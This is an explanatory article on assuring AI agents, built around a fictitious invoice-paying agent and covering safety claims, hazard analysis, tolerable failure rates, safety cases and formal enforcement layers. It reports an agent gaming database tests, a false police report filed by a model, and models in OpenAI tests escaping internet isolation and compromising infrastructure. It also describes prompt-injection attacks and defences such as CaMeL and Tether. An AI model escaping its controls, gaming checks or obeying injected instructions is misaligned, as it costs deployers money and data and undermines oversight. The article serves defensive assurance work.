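# How to assure the safety of deployed AI agents: proof, safety cases and stress testing

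## What assuring an AI agent means

An AI agent is a language model together with the tools and software that let it carry out multi-step tasks. Unlike a chatbot that only replies with text, an agent can also search a database, send an email or pay a bill, often with nobody watching each step. Organisations use agents for programming, customer service, research and correspondence. An agent that goes wrong can lose money or leak private records before anyone notices.

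Assurance means justified confidence that a stated safety claim about a stated system holds. The claim must specify the failure it covers, the conditions, and the highest acceptable rate (for instance, once in a million uses). Without these details, calling a system "safe" means little. *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* gives the example of a metal rod, which an engineer can call safe because it is rated up to a certain weight under a specific load and because everyone knows what it would mean for the rod to fail. Language models have no comparable rating. Nobody has fully specified what they must and must not do, and people keep finding new ways they fail.

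### The parts of an agent

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads each invoice that arrives by email, looks for the matching purchase order (the company's record of what it ordered and at what price) and pays the invoice if the two agree. The company, the agent and any figures about them are fictitious, but the design is ordinary.

IMDA, Singapore's technology regulator, lists the components of such a system in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*, a guide for businesses, gives them as a model, instructions, memory, a capacity for planning, and tools. In the invoice agent, a language model interprets the email and chooses the next step. The instructions, or system prompt, describe the job and its rules. Memory might hold notes on earlier invoices from the same supplier. The tools are a mailbox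 reader, a search function for purchase orders and a connection to the bank.

An agent's permissions and the software around its model also matter a great deal for safety. Permissions determine what each tool can reach. For example, the agent may be able to read purchase orders but not change them. The surrounding software passes the model's requests to the tools and returns the results. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this software as including runtime safeguards, channels through which a person can approve an action or take over, and logs for later audit. One such safeguard is an enforcement layer, which is ordinary software between the agent and its tools that blocks any action outside a fixed policy.

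The company will probably not have built all of this. It may write the instructions and set the permissions itself but rent the model from a developer, with no way to inspect how the model reaches a decision.

### Why the whole system needs assurance

The harm a mistake does depends on how the agent's parts work together. If a fraudster fools the model with a forged account number, a payment tool that accepts any account number will send the fraudster the money, but one that accepts only bank accounts from a register the agent cannot edit will block the payment. A test of the model alone would give the same results in both cases.

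An instruction to pay only registered suppliers is a much weaker control than a restriction in the tool. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* points out that a system prompt is text the model conditions on when it runs. It makes some behaviour more likely but does not remove any of the agent's abilities. A prompt can also fail to cover some harmful actions. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident in which Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a page about an unsolved killing, it found a Philadelphia Police Department tip form and submitted a false witness report. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. A spam filter, which was separate from the model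 and its instructions, caught the report before investigators saw it.

Harm can also occur when every part works as its designer intended. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies methods from other safety-critical industries to a coding agent inside an AI company, because hazards arise from interactions between components as well as from the failure of single components. Suppose the invoice agent can update the supplier register. A thief sends an email saying that a supplier has changed banks, the agent copies the new details accurately, and the payment tool correctly pays the account in the register, which now belongs to the thief. In the coding-agent analysis, each method at some point needed operational information that is not public. A deployer who wants to examine interactions therefore needs access to the details of the whole system, including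 those that its vendors hold.

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that engineers should treat AI components as untrusted black boxes, check them from outside while they run, and arrange several layers of defence so that no single failure causes an accident. They regard "aligning" opaque models, that is, making the models themselves behave as intended, as intractable. The case for system-level assurance does not depend on that claim, and their short position paper does not test it. They also concede that correctness is hard to specify and check for general-purpose agents. For example, an external check can confirm that an account number is on a list more easily than it can confirm that a company received the goods on an invoice. Where no good check exists, the deployer still depends on how the model behaves.

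Safety engineers also have to draw a system boundary, which Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains as a line between the parts the designer controls and the environment around them. A boundary that is too small leaves out risks the designer is responsible for, and one that is too large includes risks the designer can do nothing about. For the invoice agent, the mailbox settings and the supplier register belong inside the boundary, and the suppliers belong outside it. Long notes that safety engineers usually consider harm from a system's intended use and leave out adversarial use. An agent that opens emails from strangers cannot be assured on that basis, because anyone can send it a fraudulent email without special access.

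### What makes agents harder to assure than other software

A conventional payment program reads fixed fields from a form. Engineers can inspect its code, and the same input produces the same output each time. The invoice agent takes natural language, so an invoice may come in any layout or wording, perhaps with a note in the margin that the second delivery was short, and nobody can list all the possible inputs. Often there is also no single correct output to compare against, which software testers call the oracle problem. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, add that an agent may pass a test on one run and fail it on the next with no change to the system, and that there is no accepted measure of when a set of tests is thorough enough. They also cite evidence from open-source agent projects, where only about 7 to 8% of tests dealt with matters such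 as security, privacy, performance or resilience.

Agents share chatbots' problems of open-ended input and variable output, but they also read other people's text and have the power to act on it, a combination that chatbots mostly lack. The company's instructions and the contents of a stranger's invoice both reach the model as text. An attacker can exploit this with a prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the agent reads to make it act for the attacker. Qi and colleagues describe a flaw of this type, called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant with access to company data. A specially written email could lead the assistant to expose sensitive data without the user doing anything. The flaw became public in 2025, and Microsoft fixed it. Qi and colleagues observe that a prompt injection may produce misleading text in a plain chatbot, but in an agent with tools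 it can lead to unauthorised code execution, stolen data or irreversible actions.

The more steps an agent takes, the more chances it has to make a mistake, and an early misreading may show up only at the end. An agent that repairs software often takes more than 40 steps on one problem, according to Huo and colleagues. Jackson and Khan, of Canada's Vector Institute, report from their own work that by the time a person reviews the result, later processing that looks correct has hidden the mistake. If each step had a 99.9% chance of being right, and steps failed independently, a 40-step task would finish without an error about 96% of the time (0.999<sup>40</sup>), so roughly one task in 25 would contain a mistake. The true rate could be higher or lower, because real agents sometimes correct their errors and sometimes one error makes the next more likely.

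Agents act directly, without a person who could disregard bad advice, so a failure can itself be an incident. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists financial loss, safety risks and breakdowns in critical processes among the consequences. For example, a wrong payment may be hard to recover even if the company finds the error within an hour.

Finally, agents change often. The model's developer releases a new version, somebody edits the prompt, or the company connects another tool. Any of these changes can alter behaviour even on tasks that seem unrelated to it, so earlier test results may no longer apply. Jackson and Khan deal with this by running automated tests every night to find tasks that used to work and no longer do.

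### Four claims that a clean test run might support

*What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* sets out what a deployer could conclude if, despite these difficulties, the tests go well. In its example, a charity's agent reads donor records, answers staff questions and sends emails, and is instructed never to disclose confidential donor information. The charity runs 10,000 tests and sees no leak. The paper separates four claims that someone might then make: that no leak occurred in those tests (observation), that the agent passed the test suite (evaluation), that it will not leak in use (generalisation), and that it cannot leak (impossibility). People often move from observation to impossibility without noticing, although each claim needs its own evidence.

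The observation claim depends on complete records and a reliable way to recognise a failure. Failures can be hard to recognise. For example, a program that searches outgoing emails for donors' names will miss a message that identifies a donor only as the retired surgeon who paid for the new roof.

An evaluation claim also depends on whether the suite measures the right thing. Anthropic accepts in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that a safety claim "is only as sound as the eval behind it". Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, reports an example from the computer scientist Ion Stoica. A coding agent made a simple database about six times faster, and the result passed its tests, but it had stopped storing data. The test data followed a predictable pattern, so the program calculated each expected answer on request. Nobody had written down that a database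 must keep what users put into it, which Stoica and his colleagues call a requirement gap. The test data were also more regular than real data would be, which they call a model gap ("model" here means the assumed operating environment). Fixing one gap would not necessarily have fixed the other. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends that readers of safety evaluations ask what the researchers measured and what claims the measurement supports, as biologists do with any experiment. Developers have reason to ask the same questions, since they rely on such results when they decide whether to release a model.

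To claim from tests that the agent will not fail in use, the deployer needs test cases that resemble the real ones, a deployed system that is the same as the one tested, and a statistical argument that connects the number of clean runs to a failure rate. Even then, the deployer can usually claim only that failures will be rare. If the charity's agent handles 1,000 messages a day, it will pass 10,000 messages in ten days and go on to meet situations that no test contained. Attackers make the inference harder still, because they look for the unusual input that works, and tests on ordinary messages give little evidence of how easily they will find one.

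Showing that an agent cannot fail requires an argument that covers every possible case, which no number of tests can provide. Further training can change the model's behaviour, but it does not guarantee how the model will behave on all inputs. Restricting what the system can do sometimes makes such an argument possible. For example, if a charity's agent has no tool that can send anything outside the organisation, it cannot email a donor's details to a stranger, whatever the model produces. This assumes that the restriction works and that nobody has overlooked another channel.

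### Proof, safety cases and failure characterisation

A mathematical proof establishes a conclusion for every case its assumptions cover. The approach comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science concerned with proving properties of programs and computer chips. A proof starts from a specification, a precise statement of acceptable behaviour. If the conclusion concerns effects outside the computer, the proof also needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the agent's actions affect its surroundings. For the invoice agent, a modest proof might show that the enforcement layer never lets through a payment above a set limit. A far more ambitious one would show that the agent's payments never harm the company. Some advocates of the ambitious kind hope to guarantee failure rates of zero for complex AI systems in the physical world. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine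 learning, and his colleagues have worked on a less absolute guarantee, a mathematical bound on harm from an agent. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a commentary on their 2025 paper, praises it as a precise first step and highlights its assumptions, including realizability, which requires the true account of the world to be among the hypotheses under consideration. In 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) noted that most leading developers did not use formal proofs for safety and that it was unclear whether such methods could scale to their models.

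A safety case explains in writing why a system is safe enough for its intended use and gives evidence for each step of the reasoning. Operators in aviation and nuclear engineering have long relied on them, and a British defence standard asks for a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that covers a particular application in a particular environment. Reviewers can challenge the resulting document, which can combine proofs, test results, a capable team's failure to break the system, and facts about the organisation that runs it. AISI has promoted safety cases for advanced AI, and by 2024 both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had included versions of the idea in their plans for highly capable models. Bloomfield and Rushby argue for safety cases at the level of the deployed system, as do researchers at the University of York in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), who want the effort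 to be in proportion to the risk. It is unclear how well the method transfers to AI agents. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) observes that traditional safety cases rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known failure modes, which agents lack, and proposes reusable templates in response. Long is doubtful that better engineering practice will be enough for highly capable systems, because applying it raises unsolved scientific questions about what agents are.

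Failure characterisation produces a failure profile, a record of which conditions cause which failures, how often they occur, how severe they are and how easily someone would detect them. It draws on fault injection and chaos engineering, in which engineers deliberately break parts of a system to see how the rest responds, and on red-teaming, in which people or programs play the attacker and search for failures. Huo and colleagues want such testing to become its own research field for agents. In FAR.AI's report *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, Stephan Rabanser of Princeton University proposes rating agents separately on consistency, robustness, predictability and operational safety, since aviation and nuclear engineers never certify a system on a single accuracy score. For *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of agents through impersonation, social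 engineering, prompt injection and attempts to exhaust their resources. Such open-ended testing can find failures that nobody had thought to include in a test suite, and a single example proves that a weakness exists. Finding no failures in two weeks would have proved much less, because the researchers might have looked in the wrong places.

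## Choosing the safety claim and the tolerable failure rate

Whatever evidence a deployer plans to use, someone must first write down the safety claim. For the invoice agent, the claim might be that it pays a wrong account at most five times per million invoices when handling emailed invoices from registered suppliers. Safety engineers arrive at such a claim by drawing the system boundary, fixing the operating conditions, identifying hazards, rating their severity and likelihood, and setting a tolerable failure rate. Long, a doctoral researcher in safety assurance at the University of York, notes that this work begins at the start of development and continues until the system is retired.

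### The boundary and the operating conditions

The rented model is the hardest part of the invoice agent to place inside or outside the system boundary. The company chose it and is responsible for what it does, but the developer can change it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that the developer's updates may come without notice, so a deployer cannot assume that the system it assured is still the one running. If the developer offers a fixed version, the company can put that version inside the boundary and treat any other version as a new system.

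Engineers assure a system only for stated operating conditions, which Long calls the operational design domain. Risk depends on the environment, and a claim that had to cover every contrived situation would be of little use. The company might limit the agent to PDF invoices in English, from suppliers on the register, for no more than $100,000, each matching a single purchase order. (These limits, like all the figures about the company, are invented.) The conditions would also include the agent's permissions and the maintenance of the register by two clerks. Clerks would handle all other invoices. Tighter conditions make the claim easier to support but leave the clerks with more work.

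Conditions that held during testing may stop holding later. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle validated for certain weather and sensor performance. On the road, it has to keep checking whether those assumptions still hold and what follows if they do not. For the invoice agent, ordinary software can check the amount and the sender, but it cannot easily detect that a supplier has begun to combine several orders in one invoice. The company would have to check a sample of invoices by hand or accept that some will fall outside the claim unnoticed.

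### Finding the hazards

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), one of the main methods for identifying hazards. It treats accidents as failures of control rather than of single components. Engineers use it in aviation and for autonomous vehicles. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) considers it for agents built on language models.

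In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) begin the analysis by identifying losses. They list everyone the agent affects and what each of them values, then treat the opposite of each value as a loss. The company values its money, so one loss is paying money it does not owe. Suppliers value prompt payment and privacy, so late payment and leaked bank details are also losses. The analyst then names the hazards that could lead to each loss, such as a payment order with an account number that isn't the supplier's.

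The next step is to draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they receive. The agent sends commands to the payment tool, the enforcement layer can block them, the clerks edit the register, and a finance manager sets the limits. Bank confirmations and suppliers' complaints are the feedback. The diagram should include people as well as software. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to analyse hazards, and lists the on-call engineer among the controllers. The hazards it identifies include a model call that nobody logs and a report emailed while validation errors are unresolved, neither of which a test of the model's answers would have found.

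The analyst then takes each command in the diagram and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. Each unsafe command leads to a constraint that the system must satisfy. For the command "send payment", the results might look like this:

| How the command could be unsafe | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does not give it when it should | It mistakes a valid invoice for a duplicate and never pays | Every invoice ends in payment, rejection or referral to a clerk within five days |
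| The agent gives it when it should not | It pays an account that does not belong to the supplier | The payment tool accepts only the account on the register for the supplier named in the purchase order |
| The agent gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | It pays a new account before anyone has confirmed the change | No payment goes to a changed account until a clerk has phoned the supplier on a number already on file |
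| The agent stops too soon or continues too long | It keeps paying instalments after the contract ends | Total payments cannot exceed the value of the purchase order |

Finally, the analyst looks for the causes of each unsafe command. The agent might pay a wrong account because the model confused two suppliers with similar names, because a clerk mistyped a number, or because a thief persuaded the clerk to change it. The constraint in the second row would stop a payment to an account that the model had misread from the invoice, but it would not catch a false entry in the register. The phone call in the third row guards against the thief. *Safety Cases* (2024) recommends a similar check for completeness, in which developers first look for ways each subsystem could cause an unacceptable outcome by itself, and then for ways subsystems could do so together.

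Doshi and colleagues give an example of a hazard that involves no attacker. Their calendar agent can list events, change them and send emails. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues to explain the change, telling them about the appointment. Each tool worked correctly, so checking the three tools separately would have found nothing wrong.

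The researchers designed that example, however, and neither it nor the other work on agents measures how many hazards STPA misses. The result depends on the analysts' knowledge of the business. A deployer should therefore expect to add hazards to the list after tests and incidents.

### From severity to a tolerable rate

After listing the hazards, engineers rate how bad each one would be and how often it might happen. LIMSWiki's *Safety engineering* distinguishes qualitative methods, which look for what would have to go wrong for a hazard to occur, from quantitative ones, which estimate probabilities and the severity of consequences. The company might rate a late payment as minor, a payment to a wrong account as serious, and a leak of every supplier's bank details as severe. It can judge severity fairly well in advance, but likelihood is mostly guesswork for an agent that nobody has run yet,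 so early estimates are useful for deciding which hazards to examine first. The company sets the tolerable rate separately, by deciding how rare the failure has to be, whatever the tests later show.

Suppose the company handles 200,000 invoices a year and will accept one payment to a wrong account a year on average. The tolerable rate per invoice is

1 ÷ 200,000 = 0.000005, or 5 in a million.

If wrong payments average one a year and occur independently, about 37% of years will have none, 37% will have one, and 26% will have two or more. A company that could not tolerate two in a year would need a stricter target. An agent's errors may cluster, because one misunderstanding can affect every invoice from the same supplier. The bad years would then be worse than in this calculation.

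The target can also start from money. If the company will accept an average loss of *B* a year, handles *N* invoices and loses *L* on each wrong payment, the tolerable rate is *B* ÷ (*N* × *L*). With an invented budget of $20,000 a year, the rate changes as follows:

| Invoices a year | Loss per wrong payment | Tolerable rate per million invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $20,000 | 50 |
| 200,000 | $20,000 | 5 |
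| 2,000,000 | $20,000 | 0.5 |
| 200,000 | $2,000 | 50 |
| 200,000 | $100,000 | 1 |

An agent that meets its target this year can therefore miss it next year without getting worse, because the company sends it more invoices. The finance manager might reply that ten times the business justifies ten times the losses, in which case the tolerable rate would stay at 5 in a million. Either policy is defensible, but the company should choose one before the volume grows. It should also consider who bears the loss, because it can decide to risk its own money, but its suppliers have not agreed to a tolerable rate for leaks of their bank details.

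The target of 5 in a million applies to the whole system, not to the model alone. If the model proposes a wrong account for one invoice in 1,000, and the enforcement layer fails to stop one in 200 of those payments, the combined rate is 5 in a million. Showing by tests alone that a system meets this target would take several hundred thousand clean runs. Safety engineers also aim for risk "as low as reasonably achievable", so even after meeting the target, the company should add a cheap control that would prevent half of the remaining errors.

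### Accidents and attacks

A rate per invoice makes sense for accidental failures, such as misread digits and mistyped entries, because they occur fairly regularly as long as the work stays the same. The frequency of attacks, however, depends on how often attackers choose to act. Suppose one forged email in 1,000 gets the agent to pay a thief. The chance of at least one theft in a year is about 1% if thieves send ten such emails, but about 63% (1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>) if they send 1,000, although the agent has not changed. Real attackers may succeed more often, because they can learn from each failed attempt.

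Attackers also choose their targets. Suppose 2,000 of the company's 200,000 annual invoices are for more than $50,000. If errors fell evenly across invoices, a rate of 5 in a million would mean one misdirected large payment in a century. A thief would target the large invoices, so that estimate would be too low.

For this reason, a claim about attacks needs a threat model, which describes who might attack and what they can reach. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* lists the threat model among the things any meaningful safety claim must specify. The company could claim that an outsider who can send any email, but cannot sign in to its systems, cannot make the agent pay an account missing from the register. This claim doesn't depend on how many emails arrive, so it needs no frequency. It does not cover a thief who talks a clerk into changing the register, and that attack needs a separate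 claim. Where no firm limit is possible, the claim can state how many attempts the agent should withstand and how skilled the attackers are. Doshi and colleagues prefer firm limits for customer data and medical records, because if safeguards only make detection more likely, a persistent attacker may need to succeed just once.

### Absolute risk and added risk

A target of 5 in a million is absolute because it doesn't depend on how the company paid its invoices before. The alternative is to judge the agent by how much it raises or lowers the existing risk. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* observes that developers often argue that a new AI system is no worse than a human or automated system that was never formally certified.

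The two standards can conflict. Suppose the clerks made eight wrong payments a year, or 40 in a million. An agent that made four a year would halve the losses but still miss the absolute target by a factor of four. Rejecting the agent for missing that target would leave the company with the clerks' higher error rate.

Comparison also has weaknesses. The company may not know about all of the clerks' mistakes. An agent can also fail in a different pattern. It may misread an unfamiliar invoice and repeat the mistake on several hundred invoices overnight, when a clerk would have made it once. And if the company compares each new version only with the last, the failure rate can creep upwards. Ten updates that each raised it by 10%, a change too small for most tests to detect, would multiply it by about 2.6. A sensible policy would require the agent to do better than the clerks and also set a maximum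 failure rate for all later versions.

### Long's argument about highly capable agents

All these steps assume that someone can say where the system ends, where it will operate and what counts as harm. Long doubts that engineering practice alone will be enough for highly capable systems, and identifies the unsolved scientific problems in its way as those of agent foundations, the study of what agents are and how to describe them mathematically.

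An incident at OpenAI in 2026 shows how an agent's boundary can become unclear. According to *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty* (Autio, 2026), models in internal cybersecurity tests got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They turned a package manager, a service for fetching software, into a message board and shared discoveries between runs that should have been independent. They eventually compromised parts of the infrastructure of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Autio, a product manager, asks whether "the agent" here was the model's weights, one running copy, the copy with its memory and tools, or the whole communicating cluster. Each answer gives engineers something different to fix. An assurance argument that covered one run at a time would have left out the message board. *Human organisations as an intuition pump for AI's unit of agency*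 (Variengien, 2026) likewise finds that people use "an AI" for a set of weights, a single running instance, or a persona that several models share.

The same incident shows a problem with relying on operating conditions. The test conditions included isolation from the internet, and the models removed it. Engineers can normally treat the environment as outside the system's control, as weather is for a car, but a capable agent can change its environment, including the parts its safety depends on. Embedded agency, a branch of agent foundations, is the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. *embedded agency as a lens on llm systems* draws on this work and expresses doubt that anyone can give strong assurances about a system that was not designed for formal verification.

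Harm is hard to define when an agent's uses are open-ended. Long notes that definitions of harm vary even in ordinary safety work. The invoice company can measure most of its harm in dollars, but a general assistant may help with medical questions, tax returns and political speeches, and no single list of losses covers them all.

Doshi and colleagues say that general-purpose agents are hard to secure because nobody can state precise safety requirements for so wide a scope, and they recommend building agents for single tasks. In their calendar example, two short requirements cover the main losses: emails about a change must leave out private information unless the user authorises it, and the agent must promptly tell everyone attending. The invoice agent's narrow scope also makes its safety claim easier to write. The claim doesn't need a theory of agency, because theagent's boundary is a list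 of parts, its operating conditions fit in a paragraph, and its worst outcomes are mostly wrong payments and leaks.

The reply is persuasive for such agents, although Doshi and colleagues argue for it from one small example and do not compare narrow agents with general ones. It also depends on judging how narrow an agent is by everything its tools can do, not just by its job description. OpenAI's package manager had a narrow purpose, and the models still found another use for it. If the company gave the invoice agent a web browser and permission to run code, so that it could deal with awkward invoices, its job would be the same, but its operating conditions would include much of the internet and Long's difficulties would apply to it.

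## Proving limits on the actions an agent can take

Ordinary software can enforce several of the constraints on the invoice agent, such as the rule that it pays only accounts on the supplier register. The company can try to prove that this software enforces them correctly without proving anything about the language model. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) treats the agent as an untrusted component that may attempt any action. Its enforcement layer runs outside the agent and checks every tool call.

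With this design, nobody has to predict how the model will respond to every possible email. Test results for the agent as a whole may no longer apply if the model is replaced, but the proof still holds because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

### An invariant for the invoice agent

An invariant is a statement about a system that is true at the start and stays true after every step. To prove one, engineers show that it holds in the starting state and that no single step can make it false. It must then hold after any number of steps.

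For the invoice agent, let *V*(*p*) be the value of purchase order *p*, and let *paid*(*p*) be the total that the company has paid against it so far. The agent asks to pay an amount *x* to account *a* against order *p*. The enforcement layer lets the payment through only if it meets all three rules:

- **Account rule:** *a* is the account on the register for the supplier named in *p*.
- **Amount rule:** *x* is positive, and *paid*(*p*) + *x* ≤ *V*(*p*).
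- **Confirmation rule:** a clerk has marked the account as confirmed since it last changed.

The layer blocks every other request to move money. It also gives the agent no way to edit the register, the purchase orders, the payment records or the confirmations. Suppose an order is worth $12,000 and the company has already paid $9,000 of it. A request for another $4,000 would bring the total to $13,000, so the layer would block it, whether the model misread a genuine invoice or obeyed a forged one.

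These rules let one prove that, whatever requests the model makes and in whatever sequence, every payment goes to an account that was on the register for the supplier and that a clerk had marked as confirmed, and that the total paid against an order never exceeds its value.

The proof takes one request at a time and assumes nothing about the model. Before the agent starts, it has paid nothing, so the statement is true. Suppose the statement is still true when the model makes a request. If the layer blocks the request, no money moves. If the layer allows it, the account and confirmation rules ensure that the money goes to a confirmed account on the register, and the amount rule keeps the new total within the order's value. The statement stays true in both cases, so it is true after every request.

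The proof does rely on facts about the rest of the system. The layer must be the only route to the bank, so the agent must not have the bank password. The layer must also check and record each payment as a single operation. Otherwise, if two requests for $3,000 arrived together, the layer could check both when only $9,000 had been paid on the $12,000 order, and approve both. And nobody may reduce an order's value below what the company has already paid on it. Writing out a proof is a good way to discover such conditions, because the argument fails at the step where one is missing.

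### What remains possible

The theorem refers to the account on the register, so it does not protect against a false entry in the register. The confirmation rule should catch many false entries, but the layer can check only that a clerk ticked a box, not whether the clerk phoned the supplier or whether the person who answered was telling the truth.

Some harmful payments satisfy every rule. For example, a supplier might invoice the company for goods it never delivered, quoting a real order at the right price. To rule that out, the company would need a proof that covers deliveries as well as payments, which requires a world model that includes deliveries.

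*NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into checks on tool calls, shows how an attacker can work within those policies. The agent tried to send money to the attacker's account in 240 of the simulated banking runs, and the checks blocked every attempt. But in 2.8% of the banking runs with one model and 7.9% with another, a planted instruction still diverted a payment to someone the user had paid before, which the policy allowed. A dishonest supplier could exploit the same gap at the invoice company by getting the agent to pay the supplier's open orders early.

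The layer also cannot make the agent do its job. An agent that never paid anyone would satisfy the theorem. The company needs some other control to catch unpaid invoices, such as a daily list of those older than five days.

### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

The three rules limit the damage from a prompt injection, but the injected text still reaches the model that decides what to do. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps it away from that model. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain the design and extend it to groups of agents. For the invoice agent it would work like this:

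1. A planning model sees the company's instructions and a description of each tool, but no emails. It writes a short program that reads an invoice, extracts the order number and amount, looks up the order, and either pays or refers the invoice to a clerk.
2. A second, quarantined model reads the invoice and fills in the values that the program needs. It has no access to tools such as the bank connection.
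3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and keeps a record of where each value came from. Anything calculated from the invoice carries the same record.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those records against a security policy. For example, the policy might forbid payment to any account number that came from an email.

Suppose an invoice contains a hidden instruction to email the supplier register to a stranger. The quarantined model may follow it and return nonsense instead of an amount, but it cannot add an email step to the program. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this guarantee control-flow integrity: only trusted information determines which sequences of actions are possible. Untrusted data can still affect which planned branch the program takes. It can also put false values into a permitted action, so the design needs the policy check too.

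The guarantee can fail when several protected agents work together. In one experiment, a user asked a group of three agents to send a Slack message summarizing job applicants. One agent searched a database, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address. This instruction never reached the coordinator's planning model, but the coordinator's program pasted the search results, including the instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as trusted instructions and sent the email. The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents separately and blocks any instruction that contains data from a tool.

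The researchers ran 949 attacks on each of five models doing simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% succeeded when each agent had its own CaMeL protection, and none succeeded with multi-CaMeL. These averages depend heavily on two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without protection, so the benchmark gives little evidence of how much CaMeL would add to a strong model facing harder attacks. The researchers also ran the tests without any security policies, so they measured the benefit of fixing the plan in advance but not of checking the data.

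Multi-CaMeL's guarantee relies on the interpreter tracking every dependency, but according to Peters-Gill and colleagues, the current interpreter can miss some. For example, a program might set a value one way if an email contains a certain word and another way if it doesn't. The value then reveals something about the email, but the interpreter may still label it as trusted.

The protection also makes agents less useful. In a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent CaMeL reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for those two models. Most of the failures occurred because the planning model had to fix its plan before seeing any data. For example, if an invoice has a note that the second delivery was short, an ordinary agent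 can decide to look up the delivery record, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already includes that step.

Software can also check a plan written in advance before the agent acts on it. *Soteria* (2026) tests whether each plan's tool calls meet the tools' stated requirements, whether the plan can get stuck partway, and whether every path through it complies with the policy. If the tenth step of a plan were a forbidden payment, the plan would fail the check before the agent took the first step.

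### Languages for writing rules

Programmers can write the three invoice rules directly into the payment tool, but a company with many agents will want a common way to state and review its rules. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for this. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In the paper's example, the trigger is a money transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the response is to ask the user before continuing. Other responses include stopping the agent, taking a predefined action and asking the model to reconsider, though this last response returns the decision to the untrusted component.

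In tests on a simulated household robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task, such as pouring water onto a laptop, across ten categories. Without the rules, the robot completed as many as 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. The rules reduced its success rate on safe tasks only from 58.6% to 54.3%. Wang and colleagues wrote these rules by hand from descriptions of the same risks they then tested, so the results are better evidence that the language can express such rules than that a deployer would think of them. In a test of coding agents, rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught 87% of risky programs.

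AgentSpec enforces rules but does not prove that together they achieve their purpose. Some of its checks are also easy to get around. For example, a rule may flag a program as dangerous if the program's text contains a delete command, which an attacker could disguise.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems for agents that run commands on a computer. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back any message to the internet. It records the command's requests to the operating system and translates them into 11 basic actions, such as copying a file or uploading one. If the policy allows all the command's actions, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the messages. Otherwise it discards both.

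Tether also labels each file by its sensitivity and updates the labels as data moves. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and then uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and blocks the second, because the copy has made the report confidential.

The researchers wrote their 24-rule policy in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. They proved seven invariants for every starting state and every finite sequence of allowed actions. One is that an agent that starts without secret data never reads any. Another is that an agent that has seen sensitive or untrusted data cannot obtain administrator privileges. A language model wrote the proofs, and Lean checked them.

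They then replayed recorded runs of coding agents, some harmless and some containing an attack, and compared Tether with Auto Mode, a monitor in which a language model reviews each command:

| Monitor | Attacks blocked, of 344 | Harmless runs blocked, of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default settings | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

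Tether's perfect score covers only runs in which it could interpret every action. Another 28% of runs in one benchmark and 22% in the other needed a judgement about meaning. For example, if an agent has permission to edit a program, Tether cannot distinguish a repair from sabotage. The researchers also refined the policy on runs from these benchmarks, so the policy may block more harmless work elsewhere.

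The proofs assume that Tether translates each command into the right basic actions, but Sistla and colleagues found by testing that early versions did not. An attacking agent got past the first version in 40% of attempts. One gap involved hard links, which give a file a second name that Tether failed to track. After two rounds of repairs, the attacks stopped working. The theorem was valid even before the repairs, but it applied to the basic actions and not to the commands. The proofs also assume that the operating system, the software that records commands and Lean itself contain no similar errors, though they could.

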